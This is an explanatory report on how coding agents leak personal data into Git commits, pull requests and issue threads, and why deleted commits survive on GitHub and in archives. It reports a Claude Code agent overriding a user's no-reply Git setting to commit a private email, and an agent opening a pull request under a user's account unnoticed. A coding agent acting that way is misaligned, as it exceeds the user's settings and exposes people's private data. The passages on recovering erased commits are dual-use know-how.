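# Personal data in code commits, repository metadata and issue threads written by coding agents

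## What Git and GitHub record about people

Coding agents are language models that read and edit source code, run commands and can publish the result. They came into common use in the first half of 2025. Earlier tools completed a line or a function, whereas *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as able to take a short task description and return a complete proposed change. Agents also write a lot of prose, such as explanations of their changes, replies to reviewers and bug reports. Much of this goes to GitHub, Microsoft's site for hosting and discussing software, and much of GitHub is public.

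Commits and bug reports can contain information about people. A commit's header may include an email address, a sample file may include a customer's name, and a bug report may describe someone's private trouble. That person may have no part in the project and may not know that it exists. Personal data can be exposed without an attacker, as when an agent reads a customer's record while fixing a bug and quotes it when explaining the fix.

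### Repositories, commits and threads

A repository is a project's files together with their history. Git, the program that records the history, stores it on each developer's machine, and GitHub holds a shared copy. After changing files, a developer or agent makes a commit, which is a snapshot of the project with a note of who made it, when and why. The commit stays on the local machine until someone pushes it, which means sending it to the shared copy. If the repository is public, anyone can then read the commit.

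People without permission to push to a project can make a fork, which is a copy under their own account. They push their change to the fork and then open a pull request, which proposes that the project adopt the change. A pull request has its own page with a title, a description, a discussion and the diff (the lines that the change adds and removes). An issue thread is a similar page for reporting a bug or requesting a feature. In a public repository, everyone can read both kinds of page, and usually anyone with an account can start one.

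A pull request to a public project is public as soon as it opens, before any review. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, Russo (2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, all in public repositories with more than 100 stars. Only 39.7% drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's. Of the pull requests that projects accepted, 57.7% were merged within six minutes. A maintainer who spots a stranger's phone number in the diff can reject the change, but the number is already public by then.

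### A commit, line by line

Git stores a commit as a short piece of text. The one below is invented, but the format is real.

```
tree 8f3c1e07b2d94a6655ce0f7a91d3b84e2c6f50a9
parent 1b7e90d4c35af21866e0b9a74d82fc3107a5e6c4
author Marta Keller <marta.keller@example.org> 1794347232 +0100
committer Dev Anand <dev.anand@example.net> 1794368530 +0530

Fix due dates in invoice export

The export crashed for Tunde Okafor's account, which has had
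no due date since he went on a payment plan in October.

Reported-by: Tunde Okafor <t.okafor@example.com>
Co-authored-by: Coding Agent <agent@example.net>
```

The first two lines identify nobody by themselves, but the tree line leads to every file as it stood at the time of the commit, including any sample data about real people. It points to a directory listing, which, as Git's online book explains, points in turn to the contents of each file and to further listings. The parent line points to the previous commit. Git computes the diff on request by comparing this tree with the parent's, rather than storing it in the commit.

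The author and committer lines each hold a name, an email address and a time. *The Commit*, a chapter of a software team's development guide, describes the author as the person who originally wrote the work and the committer as the person who last applied it. They are usually the same person, but here Anand has applied Keller's change to the project. The long number counts seconds from the start of 1970, and the figure after it is the local offset from universal time. Keller's time is 22:47 on Tuesday 10 November 2026, in a zone one hour ahead of universal time, and Anand's is 09:12 the next day, at India's offset. One such line reveals little, but a few hundred show when a person works and roughly where. *Git Privacy*, a short technical note, lists the author and committer dates as a privacy concern, along with the dates in tags and cryptographic signatures.

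GitHub links a commit to an account and its profile if the email address in the commit matches the one on the account. GitHub also supplies no-reply addresses, which keep this link without revealing the person's actual email address. The address used in a commit depends on settings that an agent may read, guess at or override.

The body of the commit message names a customer, Tunde Okafor, and gives a fact about his finances. A trailer, which is a structured line at the end of the message, adds his email address. This is not unusual, since many projects credit whoever reported a bug, and a good commit message explains what went wrong. Git accepts any text in the message.

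All of these lines also determine the commit's ID. *Git's Core Data Model* explains that every Git object has an ID that is a hash of its contents, a fixed-length string computed from them. Changing one letter of Okafor's address would produce a different commit with a different ID. Every later commit would change too, because each contains its parent's ID. Removing a name therefore means rewriting the history from that point on, and older copies may still survive elsewhere. The manual chapter *Browsing Git Objects* prints a real commit as an example, which still shows that a named developer was at work on a Sunday evening in March 2006.

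### Where an agent can write about people

Text about people can end up in places other than commits. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a dataset of pull requests by coding agents, has separate tables for pull request titles and descriptions, discussion comments, review verdicts, comments on single lines of code, commits, file-level diffs and related issues. *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (Rooijendijk, Treude and Wessel, 2026) describes a plan to search titles, descriptions, review comments, commit messages and timeline discussions separately, because people mention the same matter in different places. A list of places to check for personal data has to be longer than either of these.

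| Place | What might appear there | Usual route to GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Author and committer fields | A private mailbox, working hours | Push |
| Trailers | The name and address of someone who reported a bug | Push |
| Commit message | A customer's name in the explanation of a fix | Push |
| Branch name | A label such as "fix-okafor-refund" | Push |
| Added lines | Real customer rows in a test fixture, user names in a log | Push |
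| Pull request title and description | An error message with a user's record inside it | Web API |
| Issues, comments and reviews | A retelling of a private conversation, a remark about a named person | Web API |
| Attachments | A screenshot of a customer's account page | Web upload |
| Releases | Names in the release notes, a data file in the download | Web API |
| Gists | A complete debugging log | Web API or push |

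A test fixture is a file of sample data that automated tests load, and copying a real record is the quickest way to make one. Snapshots, which also appear in commits as added lines, are saved copies of a program's output that later tests compare against, so they contain whatever the program displayed when they were saved. A branch name labels a line of work and is not part of any commit. Gists are pages for sharing a snippet or a file, and anyone who has the link to a "secret" gist can read it.

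The last column matters because different checks apply to the two routes. A push delivers a bundle of Git objects. Software on the developer's machine can inspect them before they leave, and GitHub can refuse the whole bundle on arrival, which is how its push protection stops known kinds of password and key. A comment is sent through the web API, the interface programs use to send requests to GitHub, and the site displays it at once. Git is not involved, so checks attached to Git don't cover comments. An organisation that scans every commit may still have no check on what its agents post to the issue tracker.

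Text from a pull request can also end up in the Git history. When a maintainer squash-merges a pull request, GitHub combines its commits into one new commit and, depending on the repository's settings, uses the pull request's description as the commit message, including any names in it.

Some of this text is in HTML comments, which are written between `<!--` and `-->`. GitHub does not display them, but anyone who fetches the raw text receives them. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments and found that 3.4% contained hidden text, not counting routine machine markers. Most of it was notes to human editors, disabled text and leftovers from tools. Some projects' own agents also used hidden comments as a shared notepad to claim tasks, hand off work and record state, and this use grew fivefold in four months.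 Nakibly and Babo were studying instructions aimed at agents and did not look for personal data. But if an agent puts a customer's name in a hidden comment, a reviewer who checks only the displayed page will miss it.

### How an agent comes to publish

An agent needs credentials to write to GitHub, and the most common way to get them is to run on the computer of someone who already has them. Git takes the name and email address for each commit from the user's configuration, and a stored key or token authorises the push. If the user has logged in to gh, GitHub's command-line program, anything that runs commands as that user can open an issue, post a comment or create a gist with a single command. The login generally covers every repository the user can write to, including those unrelated to the agent's task.

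In *The Attribution Problem*, a developer who goes by kody-w describes a contribution that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made to another person's project under kody-w's account. The agent wrote 338 lines of code, forked the repository, pushed a branch and opened a pull request, which the project merged on 25 January 2026. kody-w learned of it weeks later, when someone happened to mention it. The pull request's description disclosed that Claude Code had generated the change, and kody-w says the code was good. Nothing private leaked, but the delay is troubling for privacy because nobody can check a text for other people's details without knowing that the text exists. kody-w wanted a log of every fork, push and pull request instead of lines buried in the terminal's scrollback.

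Other agents have their own identity. A GitHub App is an integration that a repository's owner installs with chosen permissions, such as reading code and writing comments, and its posts appear under a bot's name. Cloud agents run on a provider's machines with a copy of the repository. In an example from Li and colleagues, a maintainer assigns an issue to GitHub Copilot, which writes a patch, opens a pull request with a detailed description, and responds to a reviewer's comment with another commit and a reply. Of the five agents in Russo's data, Copilot and Devin post from their own bot accounts, while pull requests by Codex, Cursor and Claude Code appear under the name of the developer who started the agent. Some agents run inside a project's automated workflows, where they sort new issues or review code. Nakibly and Babo note that all these kinds of agent commonly hold a GitHub token.

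What an agent might disclose depends on its context, the text the model can read as it works. On a developer's machine, this includes the files it has opened, the output of commands it has run, such as database queries, and everything the user has typed or pasted, which may include an angry email from a client. Many agents also load notes from earlier sessions. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, lets an assistant fetch issues and comments, and similar connections give access to support tickets, calendars and email. A cloud agent typically starts with less context, though a private repository and its issue threads may already contain a lot of information about people.

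All of this reaches the model as one sequence of text. Nakibly and Babo point out that a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data in that sequence, which makes attacks possible. Accidental disclosure seems to have a similar cause. The model writes its description of the fix from both the client's email and the error message, and nothing reliably marks which of them may appear in a public thread.

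### The volume of agent activity

More than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) puts the September number at 110 million, based on GitHub's yearly statistics, *Octoverse* (2026). These totals generally include private repositories. Nakibly and Babo collected every public issue and pull request that humans and agents created from June to September, 95 million in total. Most of the agents' pull requests must therefore be in private repositories, where only colleagues can read them unless the owner later makes the repository public.

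The share is lower for public work alone. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), an industry index, sampled the 1,805 most recent public pull requests and found a visible sign of an agent on 21%. That is a minimum, because an agent can work without leaving a sign. The same index attributes 83% of the visible agent output on public GitHub to Claude Code, but this percentage is rough because the index counts commits for some agents and pull requests for others. If Claude Code still publishes as Russo describes, most of what agents visibly put on GitHub appears under a human's account.

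AIDev gives an earlier point of comparison. Its first release, which the same three researchers described in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), held 456,535 agent pull requests from 61,453 repositories. Most came from OpenAI's Codex, although it had been released only in May 2025. The current release, with a cutoff of 1 August 2025, holds 932,791 from 116,211 repositories. Later papers cite both totals, and Rooijendijk and colleagues give the smaller one with the 1 August cutoff. AIDev contains only public pull requests that its makers could trace to one of five agents, so dividing GitHub's 110 million by either total would not give a valid growth rate. The dataset remains useful because researchers can read what the agents wrote.

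### Personal data and secrets

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines personal data in Article 4(1) as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Someone is identifiable if others can single them out directly or indirectly, for example by a name, an identification number, location data, an online identifier, or facts about their health, finances or social identity. The European Commission explains that the person must be living and that separate pieces of information count if together they identify one individual. Pseudonymised data also count if someone can trace them back to a person. The GDPR stops applying only if the data are irreversibly anonymised.

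The definition may change, because the EU is negotiating the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other laws. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing wording, but still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

By this definition, nearly everything of interest in the invented commit is personal data. Keller's address would still count if it were a work address, and so would a no-reply address, since it leads to her account. If only one customer went on a payment plan in October, Okafor could still be identified after the name was deleted from the message. Information doesn't have to be confidential to be personal data. A maintainer's name on a public project counts, though its presence there is normal and usually welcome. Whether a given disclosure does harm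 or breaks the law also depends on who the person is, what they expected and why the information is there.

Work on software security has mostly dealt with leaks of secrets, such as passwords, keys and tokens, rather than personal data. A company that publishes an access key by mistake can revoke it and issue a new one, which limits the damage to whatever someone did with the key in the meantime. Okafor can change his email address with some trouble, but he cannot revoke his name or the fact that he once needed a payment plan. Nor can a patient replace a diagnosis in their record.

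Secrets are also easier for a machine to find than personal data. Many providers issue keys with a fixed prefix and length, so a simple pattern can match them, and a live key almost never belongs in a repository. Email addresses also have a recognisable form, but thousands of them are in source code for good reasons, in licences, author lists and documentation. The sentence about Okafor's payment plan follows no pattern, and a reader has to understand that he is a real customer to see that it should not be there.

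## What remains after a commit or comment is deleted

If Okafor complains, Keller can remove the sentence about him from the project's page within a minute. But the earlier version will usually remain, both on GitHub and on machines that neither Keller nor GitHub controls.

### Why a replaced commit survives

A commit's ID depends on its contents, so nobody can edit a commit in place. Instead, the command `git commit --amend` writes a second commit with a new ID and points the branch at it. A branch is only a label on one commit, and Git finds earlier commits by following the parent links back from it. Once the label has moved, nothing leads to the old commit, which developers then call dangling. It stays in storage with its message, names and files until Git's garbage collection removes it. On a developer's own machine, Git also logs where each branch used to point, and by default this log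 protects a dangling commit from garbage collection for about a month.

If the old commit has already reached GitHub, the developer has to force-push the replacement, because an ordinary push fails when it would drop commits from the branch on the server. In *How to Scan Force Pushed Commits for Secrets*, Joe Leon of Truffle Security lists removing sensitive data among the legitimate reasons to force-push. But a force-push only points the branch at the new commit. GitHub generally keeps the old one and displays it to anyone who puts its hash in the web address, under a banner that marks it as belonging to no branch. The first four characters of the hash may be enough. There are 65,536 possible combinations, and TruffleHog, Truffle Security's scanner for leaked credentials, can try them all, though slowly.

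A deleted commit can also survive through forks. GitHub stores a repository and its forks as one network, and a commit anywhere in a public network can be read by hash from the other repositories in it. Leon, in *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub*, showed in 2024 that commits stay readable after someone deletes the fork, or deletes the original while a fork still exists. Leon found 40 working API keys in commits from deleted forks of three often-forked repositories belonging to a large AI company. When a company makes a private repository public, commits made to its private forks up to that day also become readable. GitHub designed its storage this way and documents the behaviour. This matters for agents because they often contribute through a fork, and deleting it looks like the obvious way to undo a mistake.

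Pull requests also preserve commits that a project's owner tries to remove. GitHub keeps a read-only reference to the commits in each pull request, so the owner cannot update that reference when rewriting the project's history.

### The search for erased commits

GitHub publishes commit hashes in a feed of public events, so no one needs to try them one by one. GH Archive, an independent project, has saved that feed since February 2011 in hourly files that anyone can download or query.

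In 2025 the security researcher Brizinov used these files to look for commits that developers had tried to erase, as described in *How I Scanned all of GitHub's "Oops Commits" for Leaked Secrets*. At the time, each push event contained the branch's latest commit before the push, its latest commit afterwards and a list of the new commits in between. A developer who regrets a commit often moves the branch back one step and force-pushes. That push adds no commits, so the list is empty, and the "before" field contains the hash of the unwanted commit. Brizinov collected every such event since 2020, fetched the erased commits from GitHub and scanned them with TruffleHog.

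By Brizinov's count, the search found thousands of secrets that still worked, though Leon, describing the same work, puts the number in the hundreds. It earned about $25,000 in rewards from companies that pay for reports of security flaws. One token gave administrator access to every repository of Istio, a widely used networking project, whose team revoked it quickly. Leon puts the number of pushes with an empty list at 15 million. In a sample of 1,500 repositories, each of these pushes led to an average of 3.68 different dangling commits, since one force-push can discard many commits. Leon concludes that tens of millions of dangling commits are still accessible. One that Brizinov picked from a 2015 file was readable ten years later.

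GitHub seems to delete some commits, although Brizinov suspects it never does. Some of Leon's requests failed, which Leon attributes to routine garbage collection or to a removal by GitHub's support staff. Still, a developer can't know when or whether garbage collection will reach a particular commit.

Both researchers looked for credentials, so their counts don't show how many deleted commits contain personal data. TruffleHog can test whether a key works, but it has no equivalent test for a customer's name. The same method of access works for personal data, because fetching a commit retrieves its author fields, message and files along with any password. Brizinov even used personal data to filter the results, setting aside commits with Gmail and similar email addresses to focus on those with corporate ones. An empty push event also hints that somebody regretted what they pushed, so a person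 looking for embarrassing material can use these events as a shortlist.

Brizinov found fewer live secrets in older commits, most likely because the secrets had expired or their owners had revoked them. Personal data in old commits does not become invalid in these ways.

The search would also have missed many erasures, because an amended commit counts as new and so the list in its push event is not empty, although the event still contains the old hash. On 7 October 2025, GitHub removed commit summaries and counts from push events to make the feed faster (GitHub, 2025), so anyone repeating the search on newer pushes would need to look up each push separately. The change also helps privacy a little. Earlier events contained the text of commit messages, so a message about Okafor's payment plan would have gone straight into GH Archive.

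In an older case involving personal data, Santilli's *All GitHub Commit Emails* published 5.8 million addresses extracted from GH Archive's records for 2011 to 2015, to show how spammers could have found them. In June 2016 GitHub asked for their removal, and Santilli force-pushed to remove them and asked GitHub to clear the old commits. By August GH Archive had replaced the addresses in its own files with hashes. Yet in February 2018 people could still download the whole list from Santilli's repository, because a pull request pointed to the old commits. The commits disappeared when GitHub deleted the pull request, twenty months after it had asked for the addresses to be removed.

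### An address that was public for two minutes

Suppose Keller's agent copies Okafor's record, including his email address, into a test fixture. The project is public and the branch already has an open pull request. Keller notices the address in the diff, has the agent replace it with an invented one, and force-pushes the amended commit two minutes after the first push.

| Time | Event | What it leaves behind | Who can remove it |
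|---|---|---|---|
| 13:59 | The agent commits the fixture | The old commit on Keller's machine, and the record in the agent's session log | Keller |
| 14:00 | The agent pushes | The old commit on GitHub, readable by hash | GitHub's support staff |
| Seconds later | GitHub publishes a push event | The old hash in GitHub's feed | GitHub, whose feed drops it after 30 days |
| 14:01 | A test service and an automated reviewer fetch the branch | Working copies and logs, perhaps a review comment that quotes the record | Whoever runs them |
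| 14:01 | A colleague pulls the branch | A clone with the old commit | The colleague |
| 14:02 | Keller force-pushes | A second event with the old hash, and a line in the pull request's timeline that links to the old commit | GitHub's support staff, for the timeline |
| After 15:00 | GH Archive releases the file for that hour | Both events | GH Archive, except in files that others have downloaded |

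Every automatic step can happen within two minutes. GitHub now releases events almost immediately, whereas before October 2025 they could take up to eight hours. GitHub's *Upcoming changes to data retention for Events API* (2024) reduced the retention limit from 90 days to 30, but the limit does not affect copies of the feed held elsewhere.

Software Heritage, a French archive of public source code, would have the address only if it happened to visit the repository during those two minutes. The same is true of a search engine's copy or a stranger's fork. All three copies would be far more likely if Keller had noticed the address a month later.

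For file contents, GH Archive stores only the commit hashes that point to them. These are enough to reassemble much of the content if GitHub still has the commits. Once GitHub deletes a commit, its files can't be retrieved unless a copy exists elsewhere. Truffle Security's *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days* describes how the company reconstructed an offline repository that had exposed a credential of the US cybersecurity agency. The company used the event records and the fact that GitHub keeps commits for as long as one fork exists.

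### Comments, emails and web archives

The displayed text of a comment is easier to correct than a commit because comments have no hashes or parents, but the page keeps earlier versions. According to GitHub's *Tracking changes in a comment*, anyone who can read a repository can open a comment's edit history, which for a public repository means everyone. If an agent edits a customer's name out of its own comment, readers can still find the name in two clicks. The comment's author, or anyone with write access to the repository, can delete the old revision from the history. This removes the text, but the history still shows who made the edit and when. Okafor could not delete the revision because he did not write the comment and does not have write access.

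GitHub emails the text of a new comment to people who follow the thread and have email notifications switched on. These emails arrive before anyone has had time to review the comment, and editing or deleting it later does not change them.

Comments also differ from files in the event feed, because a comment event contains the text itself. *OpenGitHub*, a public dataset built on GH Archive, has columns for the full text of issues and comments. In March 2026 its live collection saved the full data of 9.3 million events over two days, most of them within minutes. If an agent posts a client's name and deletes the comment an hour later, the archived event still includes the name, and anyone can find it with a text search, without a hash.

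Search engines may keep showing a snippet of the old text until they next crawl the page, and web archives store dated snapshots. Santilli's project page still links to two snapshots from before the addresses were removed.

### How to remove data from GitHub

GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* sets out the current procedure for someone who controls the repository. It starts with git-filter-repo, a program that goes through the whole history and writes a new version of it. The owner can drop a file entirely or replace particular strings, and then overwrites the copy on GitHub:

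```
git-filter-repo --sensitive-data-removal --replace-text ../replacements.txt
git push --force --mirror origin
```

The first command changes the contents of text files but not commit messages or author fields, which need other options of the same program. This is easy to overlook if the agent put the customer's name in both the fixture and the commit message explaining the fix. The second command updates everything except the read-only references for pull requests.

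For those, the owner has to contact GitHub support with the name of the repository, the number of affected pull requests and the first commits that the rewrite changed. Support can then delete the pull requests or cut their links to the old commits, run garbage collection on the server and clear cached pages. It does so only if the owner has cleaned up everything else and no fork still leads to the data. It also helps only with sensitive data whose risk the owner cannot remove by changing a credential. A customer's medical record should meet that condition more easily than a password, because it can't be replaced. However, GitHub decides what counts as sensitive, and an ordinary work address may not qualify.

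GitHub cannot clean other people's clones and does not give out contact details for the owners of forks, so the repository's owner has to find these people and persuade them to clean their copies. A colleague with an old clone who pulls and then pushes will put the data back, and an agent still working in an old copy could presumably do the same. Rewriting the history also strips cryptographic signatures and breaks the diffs of closed pull requests. GitHub also warns that anyone with an old clone can compare it with the new history and see what the owner wanted to hide. Despite these drawbacks, the US Department of Veterans Affairs gives its developers much the same steps for removing personal and health information.

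Someone like Okafor, who has no control over the repository, can ask GitHub directly to remove content under its Private Information Removal Policy. The policy defines private information as content that should have stayed confidential and whose publication creates "a specific or targeted security risk", meaning physical danger, identity theft or a greater chance of unauthorised access. A social security number qualifies, but Okafor's payment plan probably does not, and neither does an unkind remark about him. The policy excludes "privacy complaints", which go to a separate contact form.

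A removal request to GitHub must include a link to each file, the line numbers and an explanation of the risk. In most cases GitHub first asks the repository's creator to make the change, and disables the repository if the creator doesn't report the change in time. If the creator disputes the claim, GitHub generally leaves the two sides to settle it. The requester also has to list the forks, although GitHub may disable a whole network of more than 100 repositories if a representative sample contains the same content. The requester therefore has to find the data, understand what a fork is and be able to point to a line in a source file.

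### The right to erasure

European law offers a broader route. Article 17 of the GDPR, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, lets people require a controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data, to erase their personal data "without undue delay" on any one of several grounds. For example, the controller may no longer need the data for their original purpose, the person may have withdrawn consent with no other legal basis remaining, the person may have successfully objected to the processing, or the processing may have been unlawful. A controller that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about the request, so that they can erase their copies and links.

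Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists exceptions to the right to erasure for freedom of expression and information, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, research and public-interest archiving, and legal claims. The exception for research and archiving applies only where erasure would defeat or seriously impair their purpose.

If a company's agent publishes a customer's record, the company is probably the controller, so the customer's erasure request should go first to the company, which can also rewrite the repository's history. In the privacy statement in force since 27 April 2026, GitHub (2026) recognises a right to erasure "under specific conditions" and takes requests by email. But when an employer supplies the account, GitHub describes the employer as the controller for most of the data and itself as a processor that follows the employer's instructions. A customer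 who writes to GitHub about such an account may well be referred back to the company.

Inria, the French research institute that runs Software Heritage, treats running the archive as a task in the public interest and keeps the data indefinitely. Deleting the original repository does not affect the archived copy. In its *Content policy*, Software Heritage offers to change how a contributor's name appears but maintains that it cannot alter or delete data in the development history. This seems to conflict with its *Archive content policy*, which allows for removing the old version if the owner has updated the original repository, and for hiding content or substituting names if the owner cannot update it.

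Software Heritage's *Alterations of the Software Architecture Archive* describes a process that identifies the objects to remove, saves them in an encrypted recovery bundle and deletes them from the archive's storage and search indexes. A removal may therefore still leave a non-public copy. ENEA, an Italian research agency, runs a mirror of the archive and describes it as a complete copy, including any personal information in the code. Until better tools exist, Software Heritage's *Takedown notices on mirrors* provides for an email that tells mirror operators what the archive has removed and why, and the operators can then remove it themselves.

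An individual requesting a takedown must supply their name, occupation, address, nationality, and date and place of birth, along with the exact location of the content and legal reasons for removing it. The policy presents this process mainly as a remedy for copyright infringement. The requirements are demanding for someone who wants personal information removed from a stranger's repository, because they must disclose personal information to make the request.

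### Erasure and the integrity of history

GitHub defended keeping commit history intact in a 2018 reply to a developer, which Lang forwarded to the Git mailing list in *Re: GDPR compliance best practices?*. GitHub argued that the right to erasure applies only to data processed solely on the basis of consent, and that it does not rely on consent for commit history. It said it keeps the history to maintain the integrity of the record, and needs the names for as long as a commit must be attributable. People who want to stay anonymous can choose a different address beforehand.

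Backes (2018), in *Re: GDPR compliance best practices?*, replied the same day that GitHub had misread the law. Consent is only one of the grounds for erasure in Article 17, and the article's wording supports Backes's view that any one of them is sufficient. Backes accepted that attribution could justify storing a name but not publishing it, and added that GitHub could rewrite history, even if doing so was inconvenient. The right to erasure exists precisely so that people can have data erased afterwards, even if they could have chosen which address to use beforehand.

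However, GitHub's point about integrity doesn't depend on its reading of consent. Hashes let anyone check that they received the code the project published, and a server that could quietly change old commits would defeat that check. Author names also record who wrote what, which matters for copyright and credit. Software Heritage also reports that people may use removal requests to take down code that others wrote, or an open-source version of a program they now want to sell.

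When a contributor changes their name, Software Heritage keeps the original commit on its servers and substitutes the current name whenever someone views it. The substituted text no longer matches the commit's hash, so some downloads of complete Git histories fail. The method also covers only commits and releases, so a name inside a file stays as it was. Biscuolo quotes a transgender developer who wanted the data changed and not just the display, and who did not trust the archive to keep a rule linking the old and new names safe forever.

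These arguments have mostly been about people who wrote the code. Attribution is a serious reason to keep Keller's name, and she at least chose to take part in the project. Okafor wrote nothing, so attribution is no reason to keep his name, which is there only because an agent copied it. His claim to erasure is much stronger than hers, but removing his name from the Git history would break as many hashes as removing hers.

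## Private email addresses in commits by Claude Code and Cursor

Many developers commit under a no-reply address because publishing their private one attracts spam and may reveal the real name of someone who uses a pseudonym. Users of Claude Code and Cursor have reported that the agents put their private addresses into commits anyway. In the Claude Code report, the model had the address in its context and overrode the user's Git settings with it. Cursor's cloud agents run a script that inserts the address every time.

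### The July 2026 Claude Code report

On 25 July 2026 a user filed a public bug report about version 2.1.220 of Claude Code. According to *Claude Code Using Your Personal Email?*, a guide by Aident AI, which sells software for connecting agents to other services, the user found that Claude Code had added a block headed "userEmail" to the model's context. The block contained the words "The user's email address is", followed by the address of the account the user had signed in with.

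The user had already set up Git with a no-reply address. The model nevertheless made commits with commands of this form:

```
git -c user.email=<personal address> commit ...
```

The `-c` option overrides a setting for one command only. Ten commits received the personal address this way while the configuration file still contained the no-reply address, so checking the file would not have revealed the problem. The commits were local, so the user could still correct them before publishing.

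This is one person's account, though it includes the version, the relevant part of the program and steps to reproduce the problem. In a Reddit discussion, several other people described similar behaviour in commits, the author fields of software packages, the agent's output and requests to websites. These reports don't show how often it happens. When Aident AI wrote its guide, the issue was still open, and Anthropic had not explained in the thread why the address was there or offered a supported way to leave it out.

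The sentence about the user's address was probably not new in July, because an analysis of Claude Code's program dated 30 June (thereallo, 2026) includes code that adds the same sentence to the context whenever an address is available. An agent could use the address harmlessly, for example to tell the user's commits from a colleague's. But the sentence doesn't specify what the address is for or limit its use, and a model about to make a commit may well treat it as the address to use.

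### How Git chooses an address

Git determines the author's and committer's email addresses separately. For each, it checks a list of sources in order and uses the first address it finds. Git's manual gives most of the order, and its configuration reference adds the settings that apply to only one role.

| Where Git looks, in order | Example | How an agent can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable for the role | `GIT_AUTHOR_EMAIL` | Set the variable in front of a command |
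| Setting for the role | `author.email` | Use `-c`, or change a configuration file |
| General setting | `user.email` | Use `-c`, or change a configuration file |
| General environment variable | `EMAIL` | Set the variable |
| A guess | `marta@laptop.example.org` | Work on a new machine where nobody has set an address |

An environment variable is a named value that a program receives when it starts. The `--author` option of `git commit` overrides the whole list, but only for the author.

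The same setting can also have different values in different places. Each repository has its own configuration file, and Git falls back on a file for the user and then on one for the whole machine. A value given with `-c` overrides all three files.

Suppose Keller's user file contains her no-reply address, and her agent runs `git -c user.email=marta.keller@example.org commit`. Git finds no environment variable or setting specific to the author or committer, so it uses `user.email`. The value on the command line overrides the one in Keller's file, so both the author and committer fields contain her private address.

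Keller could have used this order to block the override in the July report. Environment variables for the two roles rank above `user.email`, even when `user.email` is set on the command line, so the override would have had no effect if she had started the agent with both variables set to her no-reply address. Setting `author.email` and `committer.email` in a configuration file would also have worked. An agent can get around either measure, but only with a different command from the one in the report.

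If Git finds no email address, it builds one from the user's login name and the machine's name. On an office laptop, this address may reveal the person's login name and employer, while on a cloud agent's machine it is more likely to belong to nobody.

Correcting the setting does not change existing commits. `git commit --amend` keeps the original author and updates only the committer, so an agent that corrects the setting and then amends the commit will leave the private address in the author field unless it adds `--reset-author`.

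### Anthropic's account email check

On 3 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) added a check to Claude Code that asked the user before a web request or shell command sent their account's email address to the network. Six days later, Anthropic narrowed the check so that it refuses a shell command only if the command contains the address and names a User-Agent, and refuses without asking. According to the changelog, Anthropic did this to stop the prompt from interrupting other commands and scheduled runs.

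A User-Agent is the label a program uses to identify itself to a web server. Some web services ask for a contact address in it, so an agent writing a download command might fill in the user's. The narrowed check seems aimed at this case, which resembles the complaints about requests to websites in the Reddit discussion.

It would not have prevented the ten commits, because a command such as `git -c user.email=...` doesn't name a User-Agent. The November 3 version probably wouldn't have caught that command either, because making a commit sends nothing to the network. The later `git push` does send the address, but inside the commits, so the address doesn't appear in the text of the command. Neither changelog entry mentions Git.

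Narrowing the check also removed some protection for other kinds of text. As first described, the check should have stopped a shell command that posted the user's address in a GitHub comment, but under the current wording that command would normally run. The interruptions were a problem, though, because nobody may be there to answer a prompt during a scheduled run.

### Cursor's co-author trailers

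Cursor's cloud agents commit under the name "Cursor Agent" and add the user in a Co-authored-by trailer. A Cursor employee described this arrangement in the 2026 forum thread *Commit attribution opt-out ignored*, after a user complained that turning off attribution had not worked. That setting removes only the "Made with Cursor" trailer, which Cursor's agent adds when it runs in the editor or on the command line, and cloud agents had no equivalent setting.

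Hexcles reports in *Cloud Agent injects the wrong email in the Co-authored-by git hook* that Cursor put the wrong address for the user in the Co-authored-by trailer. Hexcles's GitHub account had a personal address as its primary address and a work address added to it, and the Cursor account used the work address. When a cloud agent opened a pull request in the employer's organisation, the trailer contained the personal address.

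A Cursor employee confirmed that the company always uses the GitHub account's primary address, and agreed that this was "not ideal". The only workaround the employee could suggest was changing the primary address.

Cursor adds the trailer with a hook, a script that Git runs at a fixed point in making a commit. The model doesn't choose the address, so instructions to the model cannot reliably change it. Cursor's problem should therefore affect every cloud commit by a user in Hexcles's position, whereas Claude Code's override may happen only occasionally. Cursor's problem should also be easier to fix, because Cursor could put the user's GitHub no-reply address in the trailer and GitHub would still credit the right account.

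Private email addresses have also ended up in commits without an agent's involvement. leighmcculloch reported that gitsign, a program for signing commits, retrieved users' private addresses when they logged in through GitHub and put them in the signed commits, even if the users had told GitHub to keep the addresses private. leighmcculloch proposed using the GitHub username or the no-reply address instead.

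Claude Code, Cursor and gitsign all had the address because someone had signed in to an account. People give an address at sign-in so that a company can identify and contact them, and they don't expect the software to copy it into a public commit history.

### How a wrong address credits someone else

If an agent avoids the user's private address but uses one that isn't the user's, GitHub can credit the commit to someone else, because it attributes commits by email address alone. *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* (Holtgrave, Friedrich et al., 2025) explains that GitHub matches any address on an account, including secondary ones. GitHub does not require the person who pushes the commit to own the credited account, and it does not notify the account's owner.

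Holtgrave and colleagues demonstrated this by pushing a commit of their own under the address of Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating dependencies. GitHub displayed it like a real Dependabot commit. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Who’s Pushing the Code?*, show that one command is enough to change the identity:

```
git config --global user.email <someone else's address>
```

Both papers are about deliberate impersonation, but an agent can cause the same result by mistake. Suppose an agent doesn't have Keller's address and invents `m.keller@example.com`. If that address belongs to the GitHub account of a different person, Martin Keller, GitHub will name Martin as the author and link to his profile, even if he has never seen the code or heard of the project.

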